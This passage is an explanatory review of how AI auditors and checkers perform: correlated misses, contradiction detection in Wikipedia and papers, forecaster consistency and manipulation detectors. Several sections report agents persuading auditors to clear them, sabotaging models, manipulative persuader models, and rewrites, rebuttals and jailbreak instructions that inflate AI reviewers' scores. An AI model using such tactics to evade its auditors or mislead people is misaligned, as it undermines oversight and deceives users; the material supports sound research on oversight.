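If 2% of sessions were flagged, a false-positive rate of only 1% would make about half of the flags wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes several precautions against false positives. Claude Fable drafted detailed criteria from examples, and researchers revised them by hand. They then tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, read cases the auditor had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically review every severe case. This second review can remove false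 alarms but can't recover problems the first auditor missed.

### When two auditors make the same mistake

A second auditor can also search for what the first one missed, but it helps less if the two tend to miss the same problems. If each misses 10% of real problems and their misses are independent, the pair will miss 1% (10% of 10%). If they miss exactly the same problems, the pair will miss 10%, the same as one auditor alone.

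Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each auditor misses and c is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + c × m(1 − m)

If two auditors each miss 10% of problems and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of problems, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The correlation therefore removes half of the benefit of adding the second auditor. An organisation can measure this overlap by giving both auditors the same labelled transcripts and counting the problems that neither catches.

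The organisation must also decide what to do when the auditors disagree. Suppose each has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 transcripts with 100 real problems, investigating everything either auditor flags would catch 99 problems but produce about 965 false alarms. Investigating only what both flag would cut the false alarms to about 25 but catch only 81 problems. Zhang's second reader follows the stricter rule, which suits estimating severe cases better than finding all of them.

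The agents under audit can also cause errors in the audit. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an auditor that reviewed the work of a chain of AI agents, some of which had reported defects. The auditor never claimed a defect in 7,996 cases with no defect and no report of one. But when an agent had wrongly reported a defect, the auditor often repeated the accusation, blaming an innocent party in 34% of cases when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and 63% when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the Claude agents, the auditor was more likely to claim a defect after a false report (75%) than when a defect really existed (40%).

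Testing this auditor only on the cases without reports would have given a false-positive rate of zero. The auditor seems to have relied on what the agents said and done little checking of its own, so most of its errors repeated theirs. An agent can also persuade an auditor to clear it, as happened in 12% of cases in the blog experiment *Who Audits the Auditors?*.

The auditor's instructions can also introduce errors. In *Audit Without Verification*, an earlier version of the instructions told the auditor that a defect existed, and the auditor agreed in 62% of the clean, unreported cases with the GPT agents and 83% with the Claude agents. Auditors given the same leading question may therefore agree with each other only because of the question.

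A related worry is self-preference, in which a model judges its own work, or that of a closely related model, too leniently. The Hugging Face case raises this possibility because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to review agents that nearly all ran on OpenAI models. The case can't settle the matter, because nobody knows whether another company's model would have been less sympathetic. An auditor that adopts the viewpoint of any agent it reads about, related or not, would have produced the same lenient accounts.

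*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested for this kind of bias. Its main auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, belonged to the same family as two of the agents it was auditing for cheating, so Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each audited 40 of the runs. They found no cheating in any of the 120 audits. Each auditor also reviewed five runs in which an agent was known to have cheated, and caught all five.

These results are mildly reassuring. Even a biased auditor would have cleared the 40 agents if none had cheated, and if some had, all three auditors missed it. The five known cases are better evidence, but an auditor that misses 30% of cheating would still catch all five about one time in six. A stronger test would use many known cases from several model families and compare how often each auditor misses misconduct by its own family and by others. Hall and Thompson say they have begun to study whether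 models favour others from the same company.

A person is less likely than another language model to miss the same things as an AI auditor, and can read a few transcripts even when there are too many to read them all. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that engaged in sabotage. The automated auditor exposed only one of them by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

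## Finding contradictions and errors in Wikipedia and research papers

If an agent reports that it converted a set of tests but its transcript shows that it deleted one, an auditor can point out the contradiction without deciding whether the agent lied or made a mistake. Most evidence about this kind of checking comes from encyclopedia articles and research papers.

How hard a contradiction is to find depends on where the two statements are. If both are in one document, a model can often read all of it at once. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics paper that gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. If the statements are in different documents, the auditor has to search for the other one, perhaps among millions of pages. An auditor that checks an output against its source, such as a citation against the cited work,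 can skip that search but has to open the source and read it closely.

Models often miss errors that require close reading. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on checking legal citations against the cited cases, and they caught nearly all the easy errors. When a citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in legal briefs. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested models on finding discrepancies between research papers and their published code. GPT-5 found 51% of 129 discrepancies in 20 papers, and 88% of those it reported were correct.

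### CLAIRE: contradictions across Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford University to find statements in the English Wikipedia that contradict each other. Unlike an ordinary fact-checker, CLAIRE can't stop once it finds a passage that supports a claim, because another article may contradict it. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

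CLAIRE starts with a single fact that a language model extracted from an article. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, for instance, gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. CLAIRE searches a copy of Wikipedia for passages with a related meaning, reads the results and chooses its next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up an unfamiliar term or work out which of several people with the same name a passage describes. A language model then compares the fact with the collected passages and gives a score from 0 (consistent) to 1 (contradicted). Costa's article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, so he would have been 33 or 34 in 1936.

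Finally, a person confirms or rejects the contradiction. To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, which is about half the flags and 3.3% of the facts. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or about 38 million to 122 million facts across the encyclopedia.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions, but 1.6% is a safer lower bound because the sample was so small. Neither figure measures the share of false facts. A contradiction involves at least two statements, and perhaps only one of them is wrong. A false statement also isn't counted if nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts it.

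The paper also seems to contradict itself. It reports contradiction rates of 17.7% for history and a "markedly lower" 5.6% for mathematics, but both are above the overall rate of 3.3%. The topic rates and the overall rate could all be right only if other large topics had almost no contradictions. The topic figures may instead be each topic's share of all the contradictions, but the conflict alone doesn't show which number is mislabelled.

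To test how well CLAIRE works without human help, researchers built a collection of 955 facts, 331 of which people had judged to be contradicted. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE scored a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its yes-or-no verdicts were correct for 69% of the facts, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent. A simpler system, which searched once and then made a single comparison, did almost as well. The test was harder than everyday use because it used facts that a filter had already flagged as possible contradictions. CLAIRE also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

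Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from statements that differ without conflicting. It mixed up people who shared a name and flagged rounded figures, facts about different dates and differences of opinion. Some cases are difficult for people too. One article converts New York's 1904 subway fare to $2 in 2023 money and another to $1.70, and the annotators decided that rounding could explain the difference.

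The recruited annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes to judge each fact. If CLAIRE flagged 6% of all the facts on Wikipedia, as it did in the random sample, checking the flags at that pace would take about 16 million hours. CLAIRE is more practical as an aid for editors already working on an article. Eight experienced editors tried it as a browser extension and found 65% more contradictions per hour than with other tools of their choice. However, the team had picked articles known to contain several contradictions. One editor also reported feeling "very annoyed" whenever the tool was wrong.

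### Two very different results for research papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) tests models on SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Every error had led to a correction or retraction, and the paper's own authors had acknowledged it. A model receives a paper's text and figures and has to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10.1% and 3.1%.

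Only 18 of the 91 errors were mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures. Another 37 were mistakes in equations or proofs, and 27 were duplicated or manipulated images. o3 found none of the image errors, even with four attempts at each paper.

Seven months later, Bianchi and colleagues reported much better results. Their checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or mismatched numbers, and then to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The team examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker caught 60% of them.

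If those rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be 4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. Most would be minor, since the team judged only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a paper's results or mislead a reader.

Part of the gap in precision comes from how the two studies counted correct flags. Son and colleagues treated every flag that didn't match one of their 91 listed errors as false. o3's scores imply that it raised roughly 300 flags, so its precision could have been at most about 30%, even if it had found every listed error. Bianchi and colleagues had a person judge each flag, so the checker also got credit for finding small mistakes that would never have led to a retraction.

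The way errors were counted doesn't explain everything, because o3 also raised many plainly false alarms. When experts reviewed the models' flags on a few withdrawn papers, they found only one genuine error outside the benchmark's list, a wrong unit. In a chemistry paper, o3 wrongly flagged a conflict because the ideal acid concentration was given as 0.006 to 0.016 M but the experiments used 0.2 M. The ideal range was for the final mixture, while 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before mixing.

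The two recall figures are also hard to compare. GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3, and its test did not include duplicated images. Some of the planted mistakes were simple miscalculations or typos, whereas every error in SPOT had gone unnoticed by its paper's authors and was serious enough to need a correction.

The precision of 83.2% may be somewhat overstated, because the checker's developers judged its flags themselves and sampled only papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. Some false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error.

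Bianchi and colleagues' paper has a small inconsistency too. According to the abstract, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. In the detailed results, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but 65% of the mistakes.

### Newer scores

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The paper lists these results beside o3's original 21.1%, but that figure covers every type of error. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had found 62.6% within four attempts.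 The new test also used a more lenient grader, so its results show less progress than a direct comparison with the 21.1% figure would imply.

Two studies from November 2026 planted errors in papers and tested more recent systems. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, on 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used ten psychology papers. The table shows the system with the highest recall in each test, except for Bianchi and colleagues, who tested only their own checker.

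| System | Errors in the test | Recall | Flags counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91 real, ten fields | 21% | 94% |
| GPT-5 checker | 90 planted, AI papers | 60% | 17% |
| PAT | 29 real, equations and proofs | 90% | Not reported |
| Skepthical | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |

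Recall has clearly improved, but the last column is much less certain. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on AI judges and checked mathematical flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical. Mathematical flags were the least reliable across the leading systems, with 30% counted as wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody measured how many were correct. An editor would have to read about 51 comments per paper to benefit from GPT-5.5's 71% recall.

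In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, opening the cited papers helped more with finding citation errors in astrophysics than in machine learning. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which always retrieved the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's Claude Code had access to the papers but never downloaded any. In machine learning, three systems that were not required to retrieve the papers slightly outperformed Skepthical, perhaps because the literature was already in their models' training data.

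Combining systems also catches more errors. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100, so they often missed different ones. None of these studies tested papers containing hidden instructions, which can make AI reviewers overlook flaws.

### Checking a forecaster against itself

An auditor can also look for contradictions among a model's own answers, even when nobody knows the right answer yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, do this with models that estimate the probability of future events. The simplest check asks separately for the probability that an event will happen, F(x), and the probability that it will not, F(¬x). The two must satisfy

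F(x) + F(¬x) = 1

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning an election and a 0.4 chance of not winning. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1, so an auditor can tell before the election that at least one of them is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues measure such an error by the profit a bettor could make from it without risk. If the forecaster treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins and $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The team's formula assumes a market whose prices move as people trade, which gives

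V = −2 ln( √(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x)) )

V is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 sum to 1.1, and their V is about 0.011, just over the threshold of 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but their V is about 0.057. It is higher because the same gap matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

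By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. The team tested nine other rules. One is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability that both happen.

Passing a check is useful evidence only if consistent models also tend to be accurate. The team compared each model's violations with its forecasting error once the outcomes were known. For the rule about A and B, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the simple check on an event and its negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where less consistent models tended to be slightly more accurate. The team tested only a limited range of models, and part of the correlation may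 exist because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

### Consistent falsehoods and missing statements

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but provides no information. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts conflicting forecasts until they agree. It would turn probabilities of 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for its negation into about 0.65 and 0.35. The adjusted forecasts did better on the targeted checks but were not reliably more accurate.

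If every Wikipedia article gives the same wrong date, CLAIRE has no contradiction to find. Someone who plants a falsehood can also make it agree with the surrounding text. When two articles do disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The mistake about Lúcio Costa could be in his date of birth instead of his age, so an editor has to check the original sources before correcting either article.

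Omissions are even harder to find, because there may be no second statement to compare. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of a study's plan made in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems asked about this missing information, without which readers can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the favourable ones.

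## Detecting manipulation that contains no instruction

A psychology paper that leaves out its unfavourable analyses can mislead readers without making a false statement. A chatbot can mislead its users in the same way, flatter them or play on their fears. Its replies may contain no contradiction and no command for an injection detector to find. An auditor has to decide whether the text influences the reader unfairly, and people often disagree about that.

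### A proposal to train detectors

*Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes using AI to discover manipulation techniques before a deployed chatbot uses them on people. The idea resembles searching software for vulnerabilities to patch.

Researchers first train a "persuader" model, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements the researchers know to be true or false. The model earns a reward whenever people believe it, which encourages tricks that work for falsehoods. An "analyser" model then studies the conversations and describes each trick, with criteria clear enough for a person to check whether a passage uses it. Researchers train limited "detector" models to recognise each trick. The persuader then tries again on people who have a detector's help, and the cycle repeats until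 the persuader stops finding new tricks.

The detectors could monitor a chatbot's conversations, help people judge a debate between two AI systems, or penalise manipulation while a model is being trained. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype conversation monitor. When a chatbot's reply appears manipulative, the interface highlights the wording, names the tactic, explains how it may work and suggests a hidden incentive behind it. The user can judge whether the explanation fits the wording.

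The proposal calls a technique "symmetric" if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as truths, and "asymmetric" if it works much better for truths, as deductive reasoning should. It does not need a full definition of manipulation. Suppose emotional appeals are three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. If half of a chatbot's claims were false, an emotional appeal would raise the probability that a particular claim was false from 50% to 75%. If only 1% were false, it would raise the probability to about 3%. A detector could reasonably tell the user to be careful, but an emotional appeal would be poor grounds for accusing the chatbot of lying.

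The main benefit is that the detectors are trained on new tricks before the public meets them. The company deploys a version of the model that has not had the persuader's training, so the detector should have learned more about manipulation than the chatbot it monitors. Using limited detectors also makes collusion with that chatbot harder, and people can check a sample of the detectors' flags. Even if the detectors fail, the experiments would show how easily the newest models can deceive people.

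The essay also lists serious drawbacks. A persuader that understood the experiment's purpose might hold back its best tricks. Some tricks may work only in one setting, such as advice about an unfamiliar programming language, and others may be impossible for people to understand. Experiments with people take time, and the techniques could leak. One commenter added that it may be impossible to teach the public to resist a trick without also teaching them to use it.

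Checking samples can miss rare manipulation too. If a model manipulated people in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 100 tasks would have a 63% chance of including at least one case. If it did so in 1,000 of a million tasks, the chance would fall to about 10%. A detector that reads individual passages would miss a chatbot that avoids praising a group in order to undermine that group. An auditor would have to compare many answers about different groups to find this. According to the essay, the approach should help people supervise somewhat stronger models, but not superintelligent ones, and it might achieve little.

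### Subjects without agreed answers

The persuader's training requires statements that researchers know to be true or false. A commenter asked whether the method would work for philosophy, where people disagree about what is true and about which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Training on science or history might never reveal tricks specific to philosophy, and researchers could not train on philosophy directly.

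Another commenter replied that the default in such subjects is to teach AI to imitate human reasoning. They saw few ways to improve on that, but one is to find habits of reasoning that work where people can check the answers, then apply them where they can't. Learning to recognise misleading arguments about science might therefore help with philosophy. The first commenter agreed, but suspected that philosophical reasoning is partly a different skill.

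The reply is convincing for general tricks, such as changing a word's meaning halfway through an argument, which is a fault in any subject. But the objection applies well beyond philosophy, because people also ask chatbots whether to leave a job or how to vote, and those questions have no agreed answers either.

Some evidence also suggests that detectors transfer poorly. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, trained small classifiers to recognise ten kinds of covert influence. For several kinds, the classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.15 when the same influence appeared in a new context. Larger language models may transfer better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on small detectors.

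### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

People can easily agree that a page contains white text on a white background, but they have no comparable test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains that people usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but that it is unclear whether all influence that is neither counts as manipulation. The book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) finds no good theory that explains manipulation in terms of rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and raises the possibility that manipulation cannot be defined.

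Suppose a doctor tells a smoker about a patient who died of lung cancer. The story is true and relevant, but it also persuades through fear. Whether it is manipulative may depend on the doctor's motives and on what the smoker already knows, and a detector given only the text has no access to either.

This uncertainty affects the labels that researchers use to train and test detectors. They often measure agreement between labellers with a statistic called kappa:

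κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled manipulation in dialogues with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to judge. *CLAIM* (2025) reports 0.41 on a related measure for manipulation techniques in courtroom dialogues. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored how manipulative 17 conversations were on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only six.

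High percentage agreement can be misleading. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) recruited 247 people to check an AI system's labels on 300 transcripts. When two people judged whether the same findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, because reviewers approved most findings. Reviewers rejected about a third of the findings labelled "Manipulation".

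People agree much more when the question is narrower. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. Two raters checked replies for a short list of tactics, such as ignoring the goodbye or pressuring the user emotionally to reply, and their reliability scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five apps used at least one tactic, while a sixth app used none. A fixed list makes the labels reliable, but a detector that follows it will miss any tactic not on the list.

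### Detectors with and without a list

Srivastav and colleagues measured how much AI judges depend on such a list. They deliberately made two small models produce covert influence, which avoided some of the problem of disputed labels. Half of the 4,000 test prompts triggered one of the ten kinds of influence, such as promoting products without disclosure, applying emotional pressure or falsely claiming that most people agree. The table shows each judge's recall, followed by its false-positive rate.

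| Judge | Told which kind to look for | Given all ten definitions | Given no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88%, 10% | 91%, 29% | 80%, 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82%, 11% | 82%, 21% | 73%, 10% |
| o3 | 78%, 10% | 67%, 13% | 48%, 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93%, 15% | Not reported | 98%, 66% |

The judges did fairly well when given definitions of what to look for. Without definitions, o3 missed about half of the covert influence, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the innocent answers. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, was not clearly better than GPT-4.1 because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more covert influence.

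None of these judges would be reliable if covert influence were rare. If 1% of answers contained it, only about 7% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct, whether the model was told which kind to look for or given no definitions. Without definitions, about 14% of o3's flags would be correct, but it would miss half of the real cases. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that legal bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, are hard to enforce with current detection methods.

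The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the influence was obvious and confined to a single answer. But it may have been unfair to the judges in other ways. The ten kinds of influence include insecure code and excessive refusals, which many people would not call manipulation, so a judge without definitions could reasonably not flag them. Some answers also contained more than one kind, and the scoring could count a judge as wrong for flagging a kind that the researchers had not planted.

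### Higher scores for the same science

An auditor can also be influenced by how a document presents its contents. A scientific paper rewritten to impress an AI reviewer may contain nothing suspicious for software to find, unlike one with a hidden prompt. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a September survey of 230 publications and institutional records, collects several studies of this problem. In one, Yang and colleagues repeatedly rewrote papers without changing the scientific evidence. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and 75.1% of the attempts succeeded. Some criticisms became milder or disappeared, though the limitations they described remained.

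The survey also includes *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which tested 60 papers with 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and AI reviewer. Review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The survey describes the scientific content as unchanged, but Baumann and colleagues report that some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. One of their four sets of instructions also told the rewriting model to jailbreak the reviewer, so the average does not measure the effect of style alone.

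A rewritten paper may deserve its higher score, because clearer writing can make a paper better. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewrites suited AI reviewers' preferences and added no experiments. They also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A paper can therefore score well with AI reviewers without scoring well with people, but the rewrites may still have made the papers clearer.

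More worryingly, AI reviewers may not notice when a paper's reasoning is broken. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered versions of 133 papers. In 391 versions, they broke a link between the evidence and the claims that depended on it, and in the other 540 they left the reasoning sound. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. A high score from a reviewer that responds to wording but not to broken reasoning is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

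A large test with newer models found smaller effects from wording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 2,880 versions of 120 papers, each with one aspect of the presentation changed, and had five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, score them. Changes meant to help raised scores by an average of 0.16 points, and changes meant to hurt lowered them by 0.14. The largest average gain for any combination of change, rewriting model and reviewer was 0.93 points, but some changes meant to help lowered the score. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points overall but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation. An author therefore can't count on a single rewrite to help, but could try several and keep the one that scores best.

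### Talking an auditor out of an objection

Some auditors let the party under review respond to their criticism, which gives that party another chance to influence the auditor. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 review 100 conference papers, then answered the reviews with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. Gemini's scores rose by an average of 0.42 points out of 10 and GPT-5.1's by 0.65. According to the text, scores rose for 81% of papers and fell for none, but the share that rose is given as 89% in a figure caption. The experiment did not include rebuttals with good evidence, so it doesn't show whether the models would have given those more weight.

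The same reviewers scored a paper 0.25 points higher on average when a sentence attributed it to a leading laboratory, and 0.72 points lower when a sentence attributed it to a lesser-known institution. The study also reports a 0.39-point penalty for cautious wording, but this result is less clear. GPT-5.1 marked cautious versions down by 0.26 points and bold versions by 0.24, so the rewriting itself may have lowered its scores more than the caution did.

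*Who Audits the Auditors?* examines what happens after an auditor finds a problem. The experiment used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access to systems and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI "actor" had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to meet the policy. In one example, a model had passed its overall performance test but did poorly for a group of small businesses. Under the policy, this was a problem unless the actor had disclosed the weakness or had an approved plan to reduce it. When the auditor objected, the actor supplied no new evidence, but replied that it would be reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and that later testing could deal with the weakness.

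After replies like this, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant in 12% of cases. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the figure to 4%. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. That comparison is suggestive, but the sample is small. An auditor with a true error rate of 12% would have about a 4% chance of making no errors in 25 cases. Every case lacked sufficient evidence, so an auditor that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminder also made the auditor reject good explanations.

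The essay suggests a rule for changing a verdict. If the auditor objects that the evidence does not meet a requirement, it may approve the case only if the actor supplies evidence that does or the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. In the example, proof of a disclosure or an approved plan would be enough, but a promise of later testing would not.

The essay's own objection is that this rule is too strict. An organisation would have to foresee everything that might happen, which would remove much of the benefit of using a language model. A new argument about the same facts can also be a good reason to change a verdict, and people often disagree about what counts as new evidence.

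The objection is partly right, because the organisation would have to decide what evidence to accept. It would not have to predict every dispute, though, because the auditor states its own objection in each case. A good argument can still succeed under the rule, because the auditor can withdraw a requirement it applied wrongly. This exception is the rule's main weakness, because a persuasive actor could supply the reason for the withdrawal.

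An organisation could reduce that risk by checking again whenever an auditor withdraws an objection. A second auditor could receive the policy, the evidence and the original objection, but not the actor's reply. If the second auditor upheld the objection, a person could read the reply and decide whether it contained a good argument.
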